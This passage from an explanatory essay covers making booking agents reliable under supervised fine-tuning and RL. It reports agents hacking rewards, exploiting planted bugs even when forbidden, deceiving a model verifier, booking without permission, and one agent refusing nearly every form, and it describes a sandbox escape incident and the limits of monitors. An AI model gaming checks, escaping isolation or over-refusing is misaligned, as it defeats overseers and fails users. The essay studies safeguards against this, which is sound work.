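The training loss in supervised fine-tuning doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. A model that gives the right action a probability of 1% gets the same loss whether the action it would probably take instead is a harmless scroll or an irreversible purchase. More demonstrations can make both mistakes rarer, but the loss puts no extra weight on avoiding the purchase.

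A student also learns any of its teacher's faults that the filters miss. If the teacher often books rooms without checking the cancellation terms, and the reviewers don't look for this, the student will probably do the same. This might not cause a problem until a user needs to cancel.

RL in a replica can correct such faults. The agent could book the non-refundable room, receive a cancellation request from the simulated user, and lose the reward when it can't comply. It could learn from this even if the teacher never demonstrated the right behaviour, but only if the developers had thought to include the cancellation.

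### Isolation and monitoring

OpenAI's September incident supports the use of several barriers. The company had relied on network restrictions and monitoring, but the restrictions had a gap and the alert didn't stop the run automatically. OpenAI has since added blocking controls in two independent layers, Business Standard reported. Its own escape tests are better evidence than a review on paper because agents looked for weaknesses, but the tests can't show that every escape route is closed.

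Isolating an agent doesn't correct a flawed reward. An agent trained in a sealed replica could still learn to book rooms without permission, and would keep doing so on real websites.

### Checks the agent isn't rewarded for passing

Developers can check whether a reward is misleading by tracking a second score that doesn't affect training. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the exact score fell while the reward rose. Zhang's stricter tests showed that the lenient ones had inflated the reward, though training with the stricter tests improved the models' ability very little. A booking sandbox could reward the agent for making a suitable reservation and separately record whether it had permission, at least until the developers knew how often the two results differed.

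Developers can also plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave language models access to files that sometimes contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game. In two-player games, a file might show the opponent's instructions or let the model change what the opponent read. Because the researchers had planted these opportunities, software could detect every use of them without a person or another model having to judge.

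Across 12 models, 17.2% of runs included at least one such hack. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but GPT-5.4 still exploited the planted bugs in 28% of runs. In separate tests of five models, harder games generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it.

These results come from finished models, so they don't show that RL caused the behaviour. What counts as a hack is also debatable in some games, because a model might reasonably read a file that nobody has told it to leave alone. The tests with an explicit ban are clearer evidence. To test a booking agent this way, developers could plant an administrator's page that marks any reservation as approved, tell the agent not to use it, and count how often it does.

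Planted opportunities to cheat detect only the kinds of cheating developers thought to include. They may also become uninformative if developers train against them, since the agent can learn to avoid the planted ones and keep its general ability to cheat. Zhang cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained with a correct reward hacked only 3% of the time but was still capable of it.

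### Penalties for unwanted changes

Gaia2's verifier, like Microsoft's database comparison, fails a run that makes changes the task didn't require. It is stricter because it counts each state-changing action along the way. If the agent puts an appointment on the wrong day and then moves it, the run fails even though the calendar ends up correct. Froger and colleagues see this as useful for safety. On a real account, the first entry might have sent invitations to the wrong people. But the same rule gives no credit for repairing mistakes, an ability that long tasks depend on heavily. A developer could penalise only errors that affect someone else, but would have to judge each kind of action.

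The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a correct booking earns 1, and stopping to ask earns 0.9 because it costs the user a little time. If an unauthorised booking earns 0, the agent does best by booking without asking whenever it is more than 90% sure that the user has approved. If an unauthorised booking instead earns −5, and p is the probability that the user has approved, booking is better only when:

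p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−5) > 0.9

This requires p to be above about 98.3%. A larger penalty makes the agent more careful, but too large a penalty would make it ask about everything, much as Fara-7B refused nearly every form.

The case for such penalties rests more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments comparing agents trained with and without them. A penalty also works only if the verifier detects the side effect. The database comparison in EchoStay or a similar replica can detect a cancelled reservation, but not a message that reached an outside service.

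### Reading the trajectories

A person or a model that reads the whole run can notice problems that a final check misses, such as a purchase without permission or an answer full of code. Reviewing runs is easier with demonstrations, because developers can finish the review before training starts. During RL, new attempts arrive continuously, and a slow review may come after the agent has learned from bad attempts.

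Even careful review is difficult. Zhang's first set of written rules classified 69% of the disputed programs as genuinely wrong. That figure fell to 60% and then to 48% as a human reviewer examined more cases and recognised more faults in the tests. Those programs were short and had known tests, whereas a reviewer of a 50-step booking has to check dozens of screenshots and many actions that could be either harmless exploration or the start of a problem.

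A model can review far more trajectories than a person can. But if its judgments are part of the reward, the model becomes another verifier that the agent can learn to deceive, as Gaia2's agent did. Keeping the review out of the reward avoids this problem, provided someone acts on the findings before the next update.
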